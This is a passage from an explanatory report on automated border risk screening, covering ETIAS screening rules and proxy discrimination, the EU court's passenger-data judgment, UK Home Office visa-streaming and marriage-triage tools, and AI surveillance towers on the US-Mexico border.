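- evidence from member states about particular threats or groups of travellers
- reports of disease outbreaks from health agencies

The Commission adopted the first versions of both acts on 23 November 2021, almost four years before the Entry/Exit System began recording travellers, so those versions cannot have used the border statistics that the regulation lists first.

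Frontex's Central Unit then turns each specific risk into risk indicators. Suppose 6% of visitors aged 18 to 30 from a certain country overstay, against 1% of all visitors. The unit could write an indicator that combines that nationality and age range, perhaps with a job group. Using nationality and age alone, the indicator would find overstayers six times as often as random checks, but 94 of every 100 people it flagged would have gone home on time.

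The unit has to consult a Screening Board made up of Frontex, Europol and the national units before it introduces, changes or deletes an indicator. The Fundamental Rights Guidance Board advises the Screening Board, but its recommendations are not binding. Its five members come from Frontex's rights office, Frontex's consultative forum, two data protection bodies and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), according to Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board*. FRA reports that the guidance board met in Warsaw in April and discussed how to evaluate the screening rules before and after their introduction.

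Overstay records are much better evidence than refusal records. If the database works, it will include overstays by people whom no official suspected. Refusals are officials' own decisions, so refusal figures can repeat their past choices, as the smuggling records did in the example of the two air routes. Automatic approval makes this worse, because if an indicator flags only one of two equally risky groups, officials can refuse people only in that group, and the indicator will seem accurate in the next statistics. Karaiskou and Vavoula warn of such self-fulfilling prophecies. The unit could guard against them by sending a random sample of unflagged applications for manual review, much as Canada compares its officers' choices with random inspections, but Article 33 does not require it.

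### Detroit as a proxy for race

Article 33 forbids indicators based on information that reveals a person's colour, race, ethnic or social origin, religion, political opinion or several other traits. Frontex cannot use such information even in combination with something else, because the word "solely" applies only to the ban on indicators based on sex or age.

The Guidance Board's first guidance note, *The risk for discrimination in the context of the ETIAS screening rules*, deals with proxies. Its example, as reported in Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026), is a resident of Detroit, where about 80% of the population is African American. An indicator that names the city could expose this person to racial bias even if nobody knows their race.

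Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose 100,000 Americans apply, 1,000 of them from Detroit. If the Detroit applicants match the city's racial makeup, 800 of them are Black. Suppose 12% of the other 99,000 applicants, or 11,880 people, are also Black. An indicator that flags everyone from Detroit would then flag 800 of 12,680 Black applicants (6.3%) and 200 of the 87,320 others (0.23%). It would flag Black Americans about 28 times as often as other Americans, even though the form has no question about race. Real applicants would match the city less closely, since people who can afford a European holiday are richer than average, but most of the gap would probably remain.

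Adding conditions to the indicator does not necessarily reduce the disparity. If it covers only Detroit residents under 30 in manual jobs, and they make up a tenth of the city's applicants in both groups, it will flag 80 Black applicants and 20 others. This harms fewer people, but the ratio is still four to one.

Frontex could answer that such an indicator would be based on overstay figures, not race. If visitors from Detroit really did overstay at 2% and other Americans at 1%, the indicator would be twice as good as chance, though it would send 980 visitors who would leave on time to manual review for every 20 overstayers it found. EU equality law can sometimes accept a measure that falls harder on one group if the measure is necessary for a legitimate purpose. Article 33's ban has no such exception, so whether the ban applies depends on whether "Detroit" counts as information revealing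 race. Living in Detroit doesn't establish that a person is African American, since one resident in five is not. But screening rules rely on probabilities about individuals, and it would be odd to judge their accuracy by probabilities while applying a stricter standard to whether they discriminate.

### Which indicators are left

The board's advice seems to conflict with the law it interprets. Statewatch reports that the note lists nationality, country of residence and city of residence as examples of prohibited indicators, but Article 33 expressly permits all three. The two can be reconciled if Frontex may generally use these indicators, but not when they select a group that closely matches an ethnic group. Frontex could then use a city whose ethnic makeup is similar to the rest of the country's, but not Detroit, whose makeup is very different.

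A stricter reading would leave very little. The table lists the permitted fields for ETIAS and for the parallel screening rules the EU adopted in 2021 for short-stay visas.

| Permitted field | ETIAS | Visas | Trait it may reveal | Does a passport confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age range, sex | Yes | Yes | Age and sex themselves | Yes |
| Nationality | Yes | Yes | Ethnic origin | Yes |
| Country and city of residence | Yes | Yes | Race, ethnic or social origin | No |
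| Job group | Yes | Yes | Social origin | No |
| Level of education | Yes | No | Social origin | No |
| Destination, country of first entry, purpose of travel | No | Yes | Sometimes religion or family origin | No |

Without nationality and residence, an ETIAS indicator could combine only age, sex, education and occupation. A rule about young men with secondary schooling who work in construction would cover a very large number of harmless people on several continents. It would also be easy to evade, because applicants report their own education and occupation. A smuggler who suspects that builders attract attention could claim to be a clerk. The details that are hard to falsify are mostly those that raise the most serious discrimination problems.

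The visa rules use slightly better data, since an unusual combination of destination and first port of entry describes the journey and not only the person. They also have a safeguard that ETIAS lacks, because officials examine every visa application whether or not the software produces a hit. Officials will therefore sometimes refuse people whom no indicator flagged, and those refusals provide a rough check on the indicators.

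ETIAS could still reasonably use nationality or residence when a member state has specific evidence. If police have found a trafficking ring that recruits women of a certain age from one city for a particular kind of work, an indicator based on those facts would cover few people and could lapse when the ring was broken up. Such an indicator fits the regulation's requirement that indicators be "targeted and proportionate" much better than one that flags a city because its overstay figure looked high, although the regulation doesn't clearly exclude the latter.

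### The passenger-data judgment

The EU's highest court has already ruled on a similar system. Under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send booking data to national police units, which compare them with databases and "pre-determined" criteria. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of the law. On 21 June 2022, in case C-817/19, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), states that the powers must be "limited to what is strictly necessary".

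The judges held that criteria fixed in advance cannot come from a self-learning system that changes them or their weights without human intervention or review. They reasoned that if a system was opaque, it might be impossible to find out why it had flagged someone, and then neither the reviewing official nor a court could test the result. The criteria also had to be reliable, specific and free of direct and indirect discrimination, and the authorities had to consider circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as those against.

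The court also had figures showing that, in 2018 and 2019, at least five in six people flagged by the automated processing turned out to be false positives when officials checked them. The judges did not think this made the system unlawful, because it had also found passengers who did present a risk. They relied on human review to remove the mistakes. Both sides of the argument about ETIAS can cite this figure, because flags from such systems are mostly wrong even when the criteria meet legal standards, but the officials who reviewed them were able to reject most of them. Nobody yet knows the rate for ETIAS. Overstaying is more common than terrorism, so its immigration indicators may produce a lower rate of false positives, but its security indicators probably won't.

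### How far the judgment binds ETIAS

The judgment interprets a different law, so it does not directly decide what Frontex may do. But much of its reasoning is based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU agencies, including Frontex. The court interprets every EU law to be compatible with the Charter as far as the wording allows, and would presumably do the same with Article 33.

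In some respects ETIAS should be harder to justify than the passenger system. The PNR Directive covers only terrorism and serious crime, whereas ETIAS also looks for likely overstayers, a less weighty purpose. An ETIAS hit can also lead to a refusal that stops someone from travelling. But booking records reveal more than the ETIAS form. The judges noted that these records can expose a person's travel habits, relationships, finances and even diet. A court might allow broader screening when the data are less intimate.

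The limit on self-learning systems probably applies to ETIAS too, but it is narrower than some critics suggest. The court's wording covers systems that alter the assessment "without human intervention or review", whereas Statewatch reads the judgment as forbidding any use of AI to identify risk criteria. Software that searched past records for patterns and left Frontex staff to decide which of them to adopt would not obviously be covered. Such software is a realistic possibility. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite an unpublished 2022 report by eu-LISA, the agency that builds and runs the EU's border databases, which describes using AI to look for patterns among overstayers and people refused entry. If staff merely approved whatever the software proposed, though, the human review the court insisted on would seem to achieve little.

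The Ligue des droits humains has since challenged Belgium's law implementing ETIAS, and the case has reached the Court of Justice. The law defines a security risk broadly enough to include threats to public order or to a single member state's international relations. The judges must decide whether this definition breaks the rule that authorities may process personal data only for specified purposes. The case was still pending when Statewatch wrote about it in 2026.

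### Who has the discretion?

A more basic objection is that the regulation leaves out the important choices, as the legal scholar Amanda Musco Eklund argues in Verfassungsblog's *Frontex and ‘Algorithmic Discretion’ (Part I)* (2022). Democratic states have long required the law to define and limit public power, so that people can foresee how officials will use it. Article 33 lists the fields an indicator may contain, but not which values count as risky, how many must match or how much weight each has. Frontex decides all of that in unpublished indicators. Musco Eklund calls the result "algorithmic discretion", because an algorithm ends up with powers that the legislature should have defined. She and other researchers asked Frontex and eu-LISA for documents on how the rules would work, but the agencies refused, citing public security and unfinished decisions.

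Defenders of the system usually reply that a human decides. The regulation forbids a national unit to refuse anyone automatically because of a risk indicator, and requires it to assess each case individually. Border officers have also always had wide discretion, most of it unwritten, and Musco Eklund acknowledges the bias and subjectivity of human decisions. An indicator that a board has discussed and someone must evaluate afterwards is in some ways easier to control than an officer's hunch.

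This reply is sound for refusals, but it does not cover the decision about who faces a review. An applicant without a hit gets permission automatically, while the technician from Detroit has to satisfy an official. An indicator also affects more people than an officer's hunch about someone in a queue, because it applies to every applicant who fits it until Frontex withdraws it.

The name "algorithmic discretion" is slightly misleading, however. As long as the rules consist of fixed indicators, Frontex's staff, not the algorithm, make the choices. Frontex could solve this more ordinary problem by publishing more information. Secrecy is also harder to defend here than for ATS, since nobody can change their age or nationality to avoid an indicator. Frontex has a better case for hiding indicators about jobs and cities, which applicants can lie about, but it could still, like CBP, publish the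 number of hits and refusals by nationality.

Musco Eklund's term would fit much better if Frontex later relied on a machine-learning model whose workings its staff could not explain. Derave, Genicot and Hetmanska (2022) argue in *The Risks of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the ETIAS algorithm will probably use machine learning, and Musco Eklund finds their argument convincing. They describe the algorithm as "an instrument of differential exclusion" that could harm certain groups of travellers.

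### Appealing against a refusal

If the national unit refuses the technician, she will get an email. It must name the unit, give a ground for refusal from a fixed list, and explain how to appeal and exercise her data protection rights. Applicants of any nationality can appeal, which makes ETIAS considerably fairer on paper than ATS, where a passenger may never learn that a rule flagged her.

Karaiskou and Vavoula doubt that it will work as well in practice. The technician must appeal in the member state that refused her, under that state's law. If Portugal refused her, she would need a Portuguese lawyer to contest the loss of a week's holiday. The form may state only that she is an immigration risk, and Derave and colleagues conclude that the national unit apparently has no duty to explain why. She would be suing Portugal over an indicator that Frontex wrote, perhaps based on statistics from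 other countries.

They also question how well human review protects applicants. The regulation requires an individual assessment but does not oblige officials to base it on facts about the applicant beyond the hit. They cite experiments in which people gave too much weight to automated advice, especially when it agreed with their existing beliefs. Officials are therefore badly placed to correct biased statistics that match their own prejudices.

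The reply still has force here, because the technician can show, without seeing the indicator, that she has a permanent job, a mortgage and a return ticket, and a court can overturn a refusal that ignored this evidence. An appeal can therefore correct a bad decision about one person, but it is much less useful against a bad indicator, because the next applicant from Detroit will get the same hit. An applicant who receives permission after a long and intrusive review has no refusal to appeal.

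The passenger-data judgment may help. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, notes that people with positive matches must be able to decide on a legal challenge "with full knowledge of the relevant facts". The judges also expected the court hearing a challenge to be able to examine the criteria, with some limits for state security. If the same standard applies to ETIAS, ticking a ground on a list will not be enough. The simplest improvement would be for the email to state whether the hit came from a database or a screening rule, and which of the applicant's answers counted against her. Frontex would have to give up some secrecy, but without this information most refused travellers will not know whether an appeal is worth the money.

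### Why ETIAS has not started

The launch date of ETIAS has moved many times. In 2022 it was planned for May 2023. In March 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced that the Entry/Exit System would begin that October and ETIAS in the last quarter of 2026. eu-LISA records that the Entry/Exit System began operating in stages on 12 October 2025, and the roll-out finished on 10 April 2026.

Problems with the Entry/Exit System delayed ETIAS. Queues formed at airports and busy land crossings, and an airline association called these delays a "systemic failure". eu-LISA's management board discussed ETIAS on 17 June, and VisasNews (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the agency no longer thought a launch that year realistic. By 12 August ETIAS had been postponed indefinitely, according to Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely*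 (2026). Corry (2026), in *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*, attributed the postponement to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System.

ETIAS still had no launch date in mid-October, when Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, judged a launch in 2026 unlikely. According to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* (2026), the EU has promised on the official website to announce the date several months in advance. ETIAS will therefore almost certainly not start before 2027. Travellers cannot apply yet and do not owe the €20 fee, but Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, reports more than 150 fraudulent websites aimed at them.

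ETIAS will also use the Entry/Exit System's records to help determine which groups look risky. The system counts visitors as overstayers if their permitted time runs out and it has no record of their exit. Suppose 100,000 people visit and 1,000 of them overstay. If border posts fail to record just 1% of the other 99,000 departures, the database will show another 990 overstayers who actually left on time, and almost half of its overstayers will be false. If the missing exits are concentrated at one overloaded airport, the nationalities that use it most will seem unusually likely to overstay. Using those figures to assess risk would penalise travellers for a fault in the EU's own equipment. Waiting until the records are reliable is therefore sensible, even if the delay is embarrassing.

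Frontex also lacks a data protection impact assessment for ETIAS. In a report published on 31 March 2026, it warned that this had become a greater risk. It blamed "legal uncertainty" on the Commission, which had failed to issue guidance due in 2024. Statewatch asked the Commission about the guidance and got no answer. Further delay could also affect when ETIAS must comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act gives EU border databases until at least the end of 2030, but only if they are in operation before 2 August 2027.

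## British Home Office tools that sort visa and removal cases

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, handled about 2.9 million visa applications in the 2015–16 financial year, far more than its officers could study closely. In 2015 it began using a "streaming tool" that rated each application green, amber or red, for low, medium or high risk. Officers still made the decisions, but the colour affected how much time they had. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, after campaigners took it to court. The department has since used other software to sort visa applications, planned marriages and the cases of people it may remove from the country. The public can learn more about the visa tools than about ATS, because an independent inspector watched officers use them and published figures on them.

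### How a colour changed an officer's work

The early version of the tool used a series of yes-or-no questions about each applicant, according to *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017) by David Bolt, then the chief inspector of borders and immigration. The Home Office supplied the tool with records of known abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions.

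By 2019 the tool had become a database that added up points. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) lists nationality, age, occupation, sponsor, reason for travel and travel history among the factors. The tool also counted the immigration offences and other "harm" that enforcement staff had recorded among similar applicants over the previous year. Nationality therefore counted twice if "similar" meant people from the same country.

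The figures below come from Bolt's first inspection and cover visit visas at the Croydon office in January and February 2017. The minutes are based on a seven-and-a-half-hour shift without breaks.

| Rating | Expected decisions per officer per day | Minutes for each | Applications | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 6 | 13,560 | 3.6% |
| Amber | 35 | 13 | 3,662 | 18.9% |
| Red | 25 | 18 | 6,421 | 51.4% |

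Officers had three times as long for a red application as for a green one, and could use the extra time to verify documents, telephone an employer or interview a British sponsor. They refused red applications 14 times as often as green ones. Either an accurate tool or a poor one that officers trusted too much would produce a gap like this. Officers did not refuse red applications automatically, since they granted almost half of them.

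Officers needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one without new adverse information, but usually did not need it to follow the rating. In those two months, Croydon's officers went against a green or red rating more than 3,600 times, and the office had five managers to check their work. Bolt warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already has. When his inspectors disputed some decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify those decisions.

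The Home Office firmly denied that the tool was in effect making decisions. Bolt's second inspection partly supported this denial. In August 2019, officers were granting 55% of visit applications from Africa rated red and 99.5% of those rated green. Bolt was satisfied that officers judged the red applications individually but was less sure about the green ones. The Home Office could have tested whether the ratings influenced decisions by hiding them on a random sample of applications. If officers had then refused a smaller share of the red applications, the difference would have shown the effect of the label itself.

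### The legal challenge of 2020

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, sued the Home Office with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. It argued that the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational under common law, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). JCWI's barristers said in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) that people with "suspect" nationalities received higher risk scores, more sceptical treatment and slower decisions.

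British law allows some of this, because a minister can authorise officials to examine some nationalities more rigorously, and an authorisation covering visas was in force at the time. JCWI's stronger argument was about how countries got onto the list of suspect nationalities. It alleged a feedback loop in which "biased enforcement and visa statistics reinforce which countries stay ...", as quoted by Civil Service World.

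On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. Euronews (2020) reported that this would take effect on 7 August, and that the Home Office said it had already been reviewing the tool. According to Statewatch, the claimants had asked for an order suspending the tool until it had been properly reviewed. They got much of what they wanted without a hearing, but no judge decided whether the tool was unlawful or tested the claim about feedback.

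### How a feedback loop works

Suppose two groups of 10,000 visitors each include 200 people who break the rules, a true breach rate of 2%. Officers examine 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and detect every breach among those they examine. They record 160 breaches in the first group and 40 in the second. A tool trained on those totals will rate the first group as four times as risky, even though the true breach rates are the same.

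If the office uses the ratings to divide its work, the next year it will again examine 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, record 160 and 40 breaches, and conclude that the tool predicted correctly. If it responds more strongly to the ratings and examines 90% and 10%, it will record 180 and 20 breaches, and the apparent gap will grow to nine to one. The tool can also miss a real change. If the second group's true rate doubled to 4%, officers examining 20% of it would find 80 breaches, and the group would still look half as risky as the first.

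Dividing breaches by examinations corrects this only if officers choose whom to examine more or less at random. Suppose they instead examine the fifth of the second group that looks most suspicious, and find 100 of the group's 200 breaches. The rate among those examined is then 5%, and the second group, which officers had been neglecting, looks more than twice as risky as the first.

Random checks avoid both errors. The office could choose 1,000 people from each group by lottery, whatever their rating, and examine them all equally thoroughly. It would expect about 20 breaches in each sample. Chance might produce 15 in one and 25 in the other, so the office would need to combine several rounds before acting on a small difference. The 2,000 checks would take up a fifth of the 10,000 examinations it already carries out.

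Visa decisions are also difficult to assess because refused applicants never have the chance to overstay. A random check can show whether their documents were genuine, but an office can only learn whether they would have gone home by admitting some of them. If it is reluctant to do that, it could at least decide borderline cases at random.

A feedback loop in the streaming tool was plausible because the tool used enforcement records, and internal guidance listed previous refusals among the "building blocks" of the streaming process. Both depend partly on whom officials chose to examine. The Home Office has not released the data needed to measure any such feedback.

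### What replaced the streaming tool

The first replacement did not use nationality. Staff asked whether the applicant had recently travelled to or lived in certain European countries, had been in work for two years (or had a sponsor who had), would spend no more than 10% of annual income on the trip, and would stay less than a month. Applications with at least three favourable answers went to a junior officer as "non-complex", and the rest went to a more senior one. These questions can still act as proxies for nationality, as a city can in ETIAS, because people from poorer countries are less likely to meet the income and travel criteria.

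The Home Office resumed using nationality to sort visa applications in October 2021, under a new ministerial authorisation. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) examined the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), introduced in November 2021. At the end of 2022, CARS had 41 risk profiles that marked applications as complex. They covered 21 nationalities, and none relied on nationality alone. One profile matched everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visit visa at a particular place. The Home Office justified it by showing that about 6% of the people who matched had claimed asylum after receiving a visa.

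David Neal, Bolt's successor, thought CARS appeared to comply with equality law. His inspectors found no sign in 81 of 100 sampled cases that the routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19, officers had written that they took the routing into account, but they described this statement as standard wording. In one week, Croydon staff found 80 to 100 forged documents in applications that CARS had sent for extra checks, a notable increase on the period before it.

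However, applicants marked complex waited longer. Half of those who applied on 1 November 2022 received a decision within 15 working days, compared with 92% of non-complex applicants. The inspectors also found that five of the ten equality assessments they sampled cited Wikipedia, and that one office referred every first-time traveller from Africa to a senior caseworker without a clear legal basis.

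The guidance for CARS improved on the old checks by requiring managers to review 10% of decisions in both streams. These reviews could catch careless approvals, but they do not test the profiles. The offices also struggled to complete the reviews because they had so many new staff.

Between January 2024 and June 2025, the system later marked 896,185 visit applications as complex, or 21% of the total, according to *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026). Its profiles are based mainly on asylum claims by visa holders and on refusals for deception. Asylum claims are less likely to create a feedback loop, because people come forward themselves. But claiming asylum is lawful, and a profile based on it may make it harder for people to leave a country where persecution is common. Refusals for deception can create the loop JCWI described, because officers find more forgeries where they check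 more documents.

CARS does not use data on overstaying because the Home Office's departure records are too incomplete. The department has published no exit-check figures since 2020. Without reliable departure data, it lacks the most useful independent test of whether CARS profiles identify people who would overstay. Tuckett accepts that applicants could exploit full disclosure of the profiles, but recommends more openness about how the system works.

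### The sham-marriage model

The Home Office also screens planned marriages that could give one partner an immigration advantage. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) reported that the department had automated part of this work in 2015 and adopted its current triage model in April 2019. Developers built the model by applying machine learning to three years of marriage referrals. It gives each couple a "pass" or a "fail". A fail leads to an investigation, and the Home Office can extend the usual 28-day notice period before a wedding to 70 days.

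Public Law Project (2021), a legal charity, obtained documents through freedom of information requests that suggested couples of some nationalities were more likely to face investigation. Greeks, Bulgarians, Romanians and Albanians were among those who failed disproportionately often. The Home Office's equality assessment had recognised that indirect discrimination was possible. This occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

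Uneven failure rates do not prove the model is unfair, because sham marriages may be more common among some groups. Investigation results would be better evidence. If investigators found shams at the same rate among failed couples of every nationality, the model would be flagging them all on similarly strong grounds. But if they found shams in 10% of the failed Greek couples and 50% of the others, the model would be treating Greek couples too harshly. Investigators would also need to investigate a random sample of couples who passed, without knowing the model's result. A 2016 pilot, before the current model, found that a high proportion of the investigated couples were genuine, which is a reason to run such a test.

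Public Law Project asked for the model's criteria, but the Home Office withheld some of them. When the charity began a separate legal challenge to the model, it reported that a tribunal hearing the disclosure dispute had accepted that "there will be some indirect discrimination". Its opening letter also alleged breaches of data protection law and of the duty on public bodies to consider equality, according to Local Government Lawyer. The disclosure case went on to the Upper Tribunal, where the judge saw the withheld criteria in a closed session. Couples who fail the model's assessment still cannot tell which facts about them counted.

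### Recommendations for removal

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) deals with people already in the UK. It searches immigration records and recommends what officials should do next, in order of priority. Eastern Eye (2024) reported that the Home Office has used it since 2019–20 and that it can suggest enforcement action against children as well as adults. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained manuals and training material, IPIC's recommendations can concern removals, the conditions of immigration bail and the scheme that gives EU citizens residence rights.

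Privacy International found that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, which gives busy staff a reason to accept doubtful recommendations. The streaming tool had a similar fault, since overriding its colour rating could require a manager's approval. Explanations for rejections help designers see where a rule goes wrong, and requiring a short reason for either decision would keep that benefit while removing the incentive to accept.

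The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that IPIC makes no automated decisions, "is not trained" and uses no profiling, and that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting its suggestions, according to an ICO decision. If so, IPIC consists of rules that people wrote, and the feedback problem can arise only from their choice of rules. IPIC would be profiling people if a rule estimated who is likely to abscond, but not if its rules only identified facts, such as who has exhausted their appeals. In November 2024 the ICO decided that the Home Office could withhold the rules because publishing them could harm immigration control.

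Privacy International complained to the same regulator on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, which helps officials review the electronic tagging of migrants. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* objects to the large-scale processing of migrants' data, including sensitive data, and the group says the people affected do not know enough about the tools to challenge them. Its evidence about human review comes from IPIC's design, not from a count of wrong recommendations that officials accepted. The Home Office could respond to the point about human review by having a second team decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation, and publishing how often the two results differed.

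Little of this information has come out since. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, still describes IPIC as opaque. Open Rights Group's *AI being embedded across immigration system in 'near total secrecy'* (2026) accuses officials of routinely citing national security to refuse requests for information. National security is a weak reason for withholding an acceptance rate, because knowing the rate would not help anybody avoid removal.

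The data regulator, the ICO, has reprimanded the Home Office over a different border system. In October 2024 the Home Office replaced its watchlist platform with Helios, whose users could not correct records themselves. In the first ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer make the changes. The Home Office did not introduce a temporary reporting system until October 2025. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) states that inaccurate data had led to officers wrongly detaining people for extra checks. The reprimand shows that the ICO can uncover serious faults, but it came two years after the launch. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics have threatened to sue the ICO for allegedly ignoring thousands of other complaints.

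### The Border Security Command and its borrowed powers

The government elected in 2024 created a Border Security Command to lead the agencies that work against people-smuggling. The *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025* (2025) gave the post of Border Security Commander a legal basis, and the section on the Commander's functions took effect on 5 January 2026. Parliament kept the post civilian in scope by including a section that excludes the armed forces in the chapter establishing it, and the Act's methods draw more on counter-terrorism than on the military.

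The Act does not classify smugglers as terrorists. It creates separate immigration offences and search powers that resemble parts of the Terrorism Act 2000.

| Power in the 2025 Act | Closest counterpart in the Terrorism Act 2000 | Purpose in immigration cases |
|---|---|---|
| Offences of supplying or handling articles for use in immigration crime | Section 57: possessing an article for a terrorist purpose | To stop suppliers of boats and engines before a crossing |
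| Offence of collecting information for use in immigration crime | Section 58: collecting information useful to a terrorist | To reach people who plan routes but never board a boat |
| Searching for, seizing and copying electronic devices | Schedule 7: examining travellers and their devices at ports | To find smugglers' contacts and messages on phones |

The offences let police act before anyone has crossed the Channel, which helps because overloaded boats sink and the organisers are often abroad by the time a boat leaves. The *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025* is meant to reduce both crossings and deaths, according to the government's page on it. Other parts of the Act, such as the offences of advertising illegal immigration services online and endangering people during a sea crossing, do not depend on the comparison with terrorism.

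The device power is narrower than Schedule 7 in one respect. Schedule 7 lets an officer stop a traveller at a port without any suspicion, whereas the 2025 Act requires reasonable grounds to suspect that a migrant has a device holding information about smuggling. But most people who pay a smuggler arrange the journey by phone, so officers could meet that test for a large share of those who arrive by boat, including people with good asylum claims.

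In *Unchecked Power*, the human rights group Rights & Security International argues that the government is turning flawed counter-terrorism methods on migrants, some of whom smugglers have exploited, and that this is ineffective and probably illegal. The information offence is also a problem because tide tables, weather forecasts and maps of the French coast are useful to sailors, aid workers and journalists as well as smugglers. Far more people look them up for innocent reasons than to organise a crossing, so police need evidence of what a person intended to do with the information before treating it as a sign of crime.

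## Autonomous surveillance towers on the US-Mexico border

CBP has no booking records or forms to screen for people who walk into the United States through the desert, so it looks for them with patrols, ground sensors, drones and, increasingly, towers. An autonomous surveillance tower uses software to detect, classify and track people, vehicles and animals and to alert agents, so no operator has to watch the images.

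### From a moving shape to a patrol

Suppose three people cross the Rio Grande at night, a few miles from a tower in west Texas. The tower's radar detects movement and gives its distance and direction. The camera turns to that spot, using infrared because it is dark. Software trained on example images labels the shapes as people. The Border Patrol receives an alert, and a marker that follows the group's position appears on a map that agents share. An agent then looks at the picture and decides what it shows and whether to send anyone. Construction Dive reported much the same sequence from a CBP statement in 2020, including the agent's final decision. The alert may go first to a dispatch centre, which passes it to agents on the ground, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Border Patrol*.

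The newest towers do most of their computing on site. Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* explains that a tower that recognises images itself does not have to send full-quality video to a control room. It can therefore use a satellite link and operate where there is no other network. Many of the towers run on solar power.

The shared map is incomplete. CBP had a separate project to show data from all its sensors on one screen, but the project received no funding in the 2024 and 2025 financial years and is now part of the tower programme. Some towers rely on Lattice, software from their manufacturer, Anduril, to combine data from different systems.

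Even accurate software produces many alerts for things other than illegal crossings. Suppose a tower detects 200 animals and 40 people in a day, and two of the people are crossing illegally. If the software recognises every person but mistakes 5% of the animals for people, agents receive 50 alerts. Better software could eliminate the 10 alerts caused by animals, but not the 38 caused by people who are there legally, such as ranch workers, hikers and other agents.

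Border crossings are now so rare that many towers must register far more cattle than migrants, which is a practical problem. Rahman (2026), in *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border*, reports 98,708 Border Patrol apprehensions on the southwest border in the 2026 financial year. That is about 270 a day along some 2,000 miles, or one person a day for every seven miles. This average leaves out people who got away, and crossings cluster in some places.

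Manufacturers are trying to make the labels more specific. Mike Wagner, a vice president at General Dynamics Information Technology, told Defense One that a supplier had trained its models to tell a cow from a person, and a person with a rifle from one with "a backpack that's full of potential contraband". A camera may be able to see a rifle but not the contents of a backpack, so the backpack label is a risk indicator that would also fit a hiker or a migrant carrying water.

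### Three kinds of tower

CBP still operates two older tower designs alongside the autonomous one. All three can carry similar cameras and differ mainly in how much an operator has to do.

| Type | Main supplier | How it finds people |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Video Surveillance System | General Dynamics | An operator steers the cameras and watches the video |
| Integrated Fixed Tower | Elbit | Radar and cameras feed a control room, where operators follow the tracks and video |
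| Autonomous Surveillance Tower | Anduril | Software combines radar and camera data and alerts an agent |

*Trump’s $46 billion ‘smart wall’ with Mexico bets on AI and scale* (Santana, 2026) reports that the fixed towers have a range of roughly eight miles. GDIT describes its camera towers as medium and long range, and Anduril sells a standard and an extended-range model. These ranges are easier to achieve on flat ground than among hills or riverside trees. *Elbit America Brings Proven Counter-Intrusion Systems to U.S. Southern Border* (Hartley, 2025), a company announcement, says that each of Elbit's newer towers covers 100 square miles. A circle of that area has a radius of 5.6 miles, whereas a tower that covered everything within eight miles would cover 201 square miles. Radar can also detect movement too far away for a camera to show what is moving.

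The categories are starting to merge, because CBP is adding radar, cameras and autonomous software to older towers.

### From SBInet to Anduril

The Border Patrol used staffed watchtowers in the 1930s and began trying remote cameras in the mid-1990s. The camera programmes cost hundreds of millions of dollars and largely failed, according to *Surveillance Technology at the U.S.-Mexico Border* (2024), a field guide by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

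The most ambitious attempt was SBInet (Secure Border Initiative Network), which Boeing built for DHS. It was supposed to link radar, sensors and cameras into a "virtual wall" along the whole border. *One-Third of Expensive Border Surveillance Towers Don't Work* (Tuccille, 2024) quotes a Government Accountability Office (GAO) finding that by 2010 CBP had spent about $1 billion on 15 tower systems covering 53 miles of Arizona. That is almost $19 million a mile, though the figure includes development costs that later miles would not have repeated. The programme was late and its equipment did not work well. Janet Napolitano, then Secretary of Homeland Security, cancelled it in January 2011.

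CBP then bought separate systems from different companies. Elbit's fixed towers replaced some of Boeing's in Arizona, and General Dynamics upgraded the camera towers. This avoided relying entirely on one contractor, but the systems could not exchange data.

CBP tested four Anduril towers near San Diego in early 2018 and had bought 56 more by the summer of 2020, according to Route Fifty's *CBP expands border surveillance tower network* (2020). That July, CBP declared the towers a programme of record. Defense Daily explained that this moved them from research and development to their own budget line. CBP planned to buy another 140 over the next two financial years. In March 2022, DHS merged Anduril's towers and the older systems into one programme, Integrated Surveillance Towers.

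### The law that only one company could satisfy

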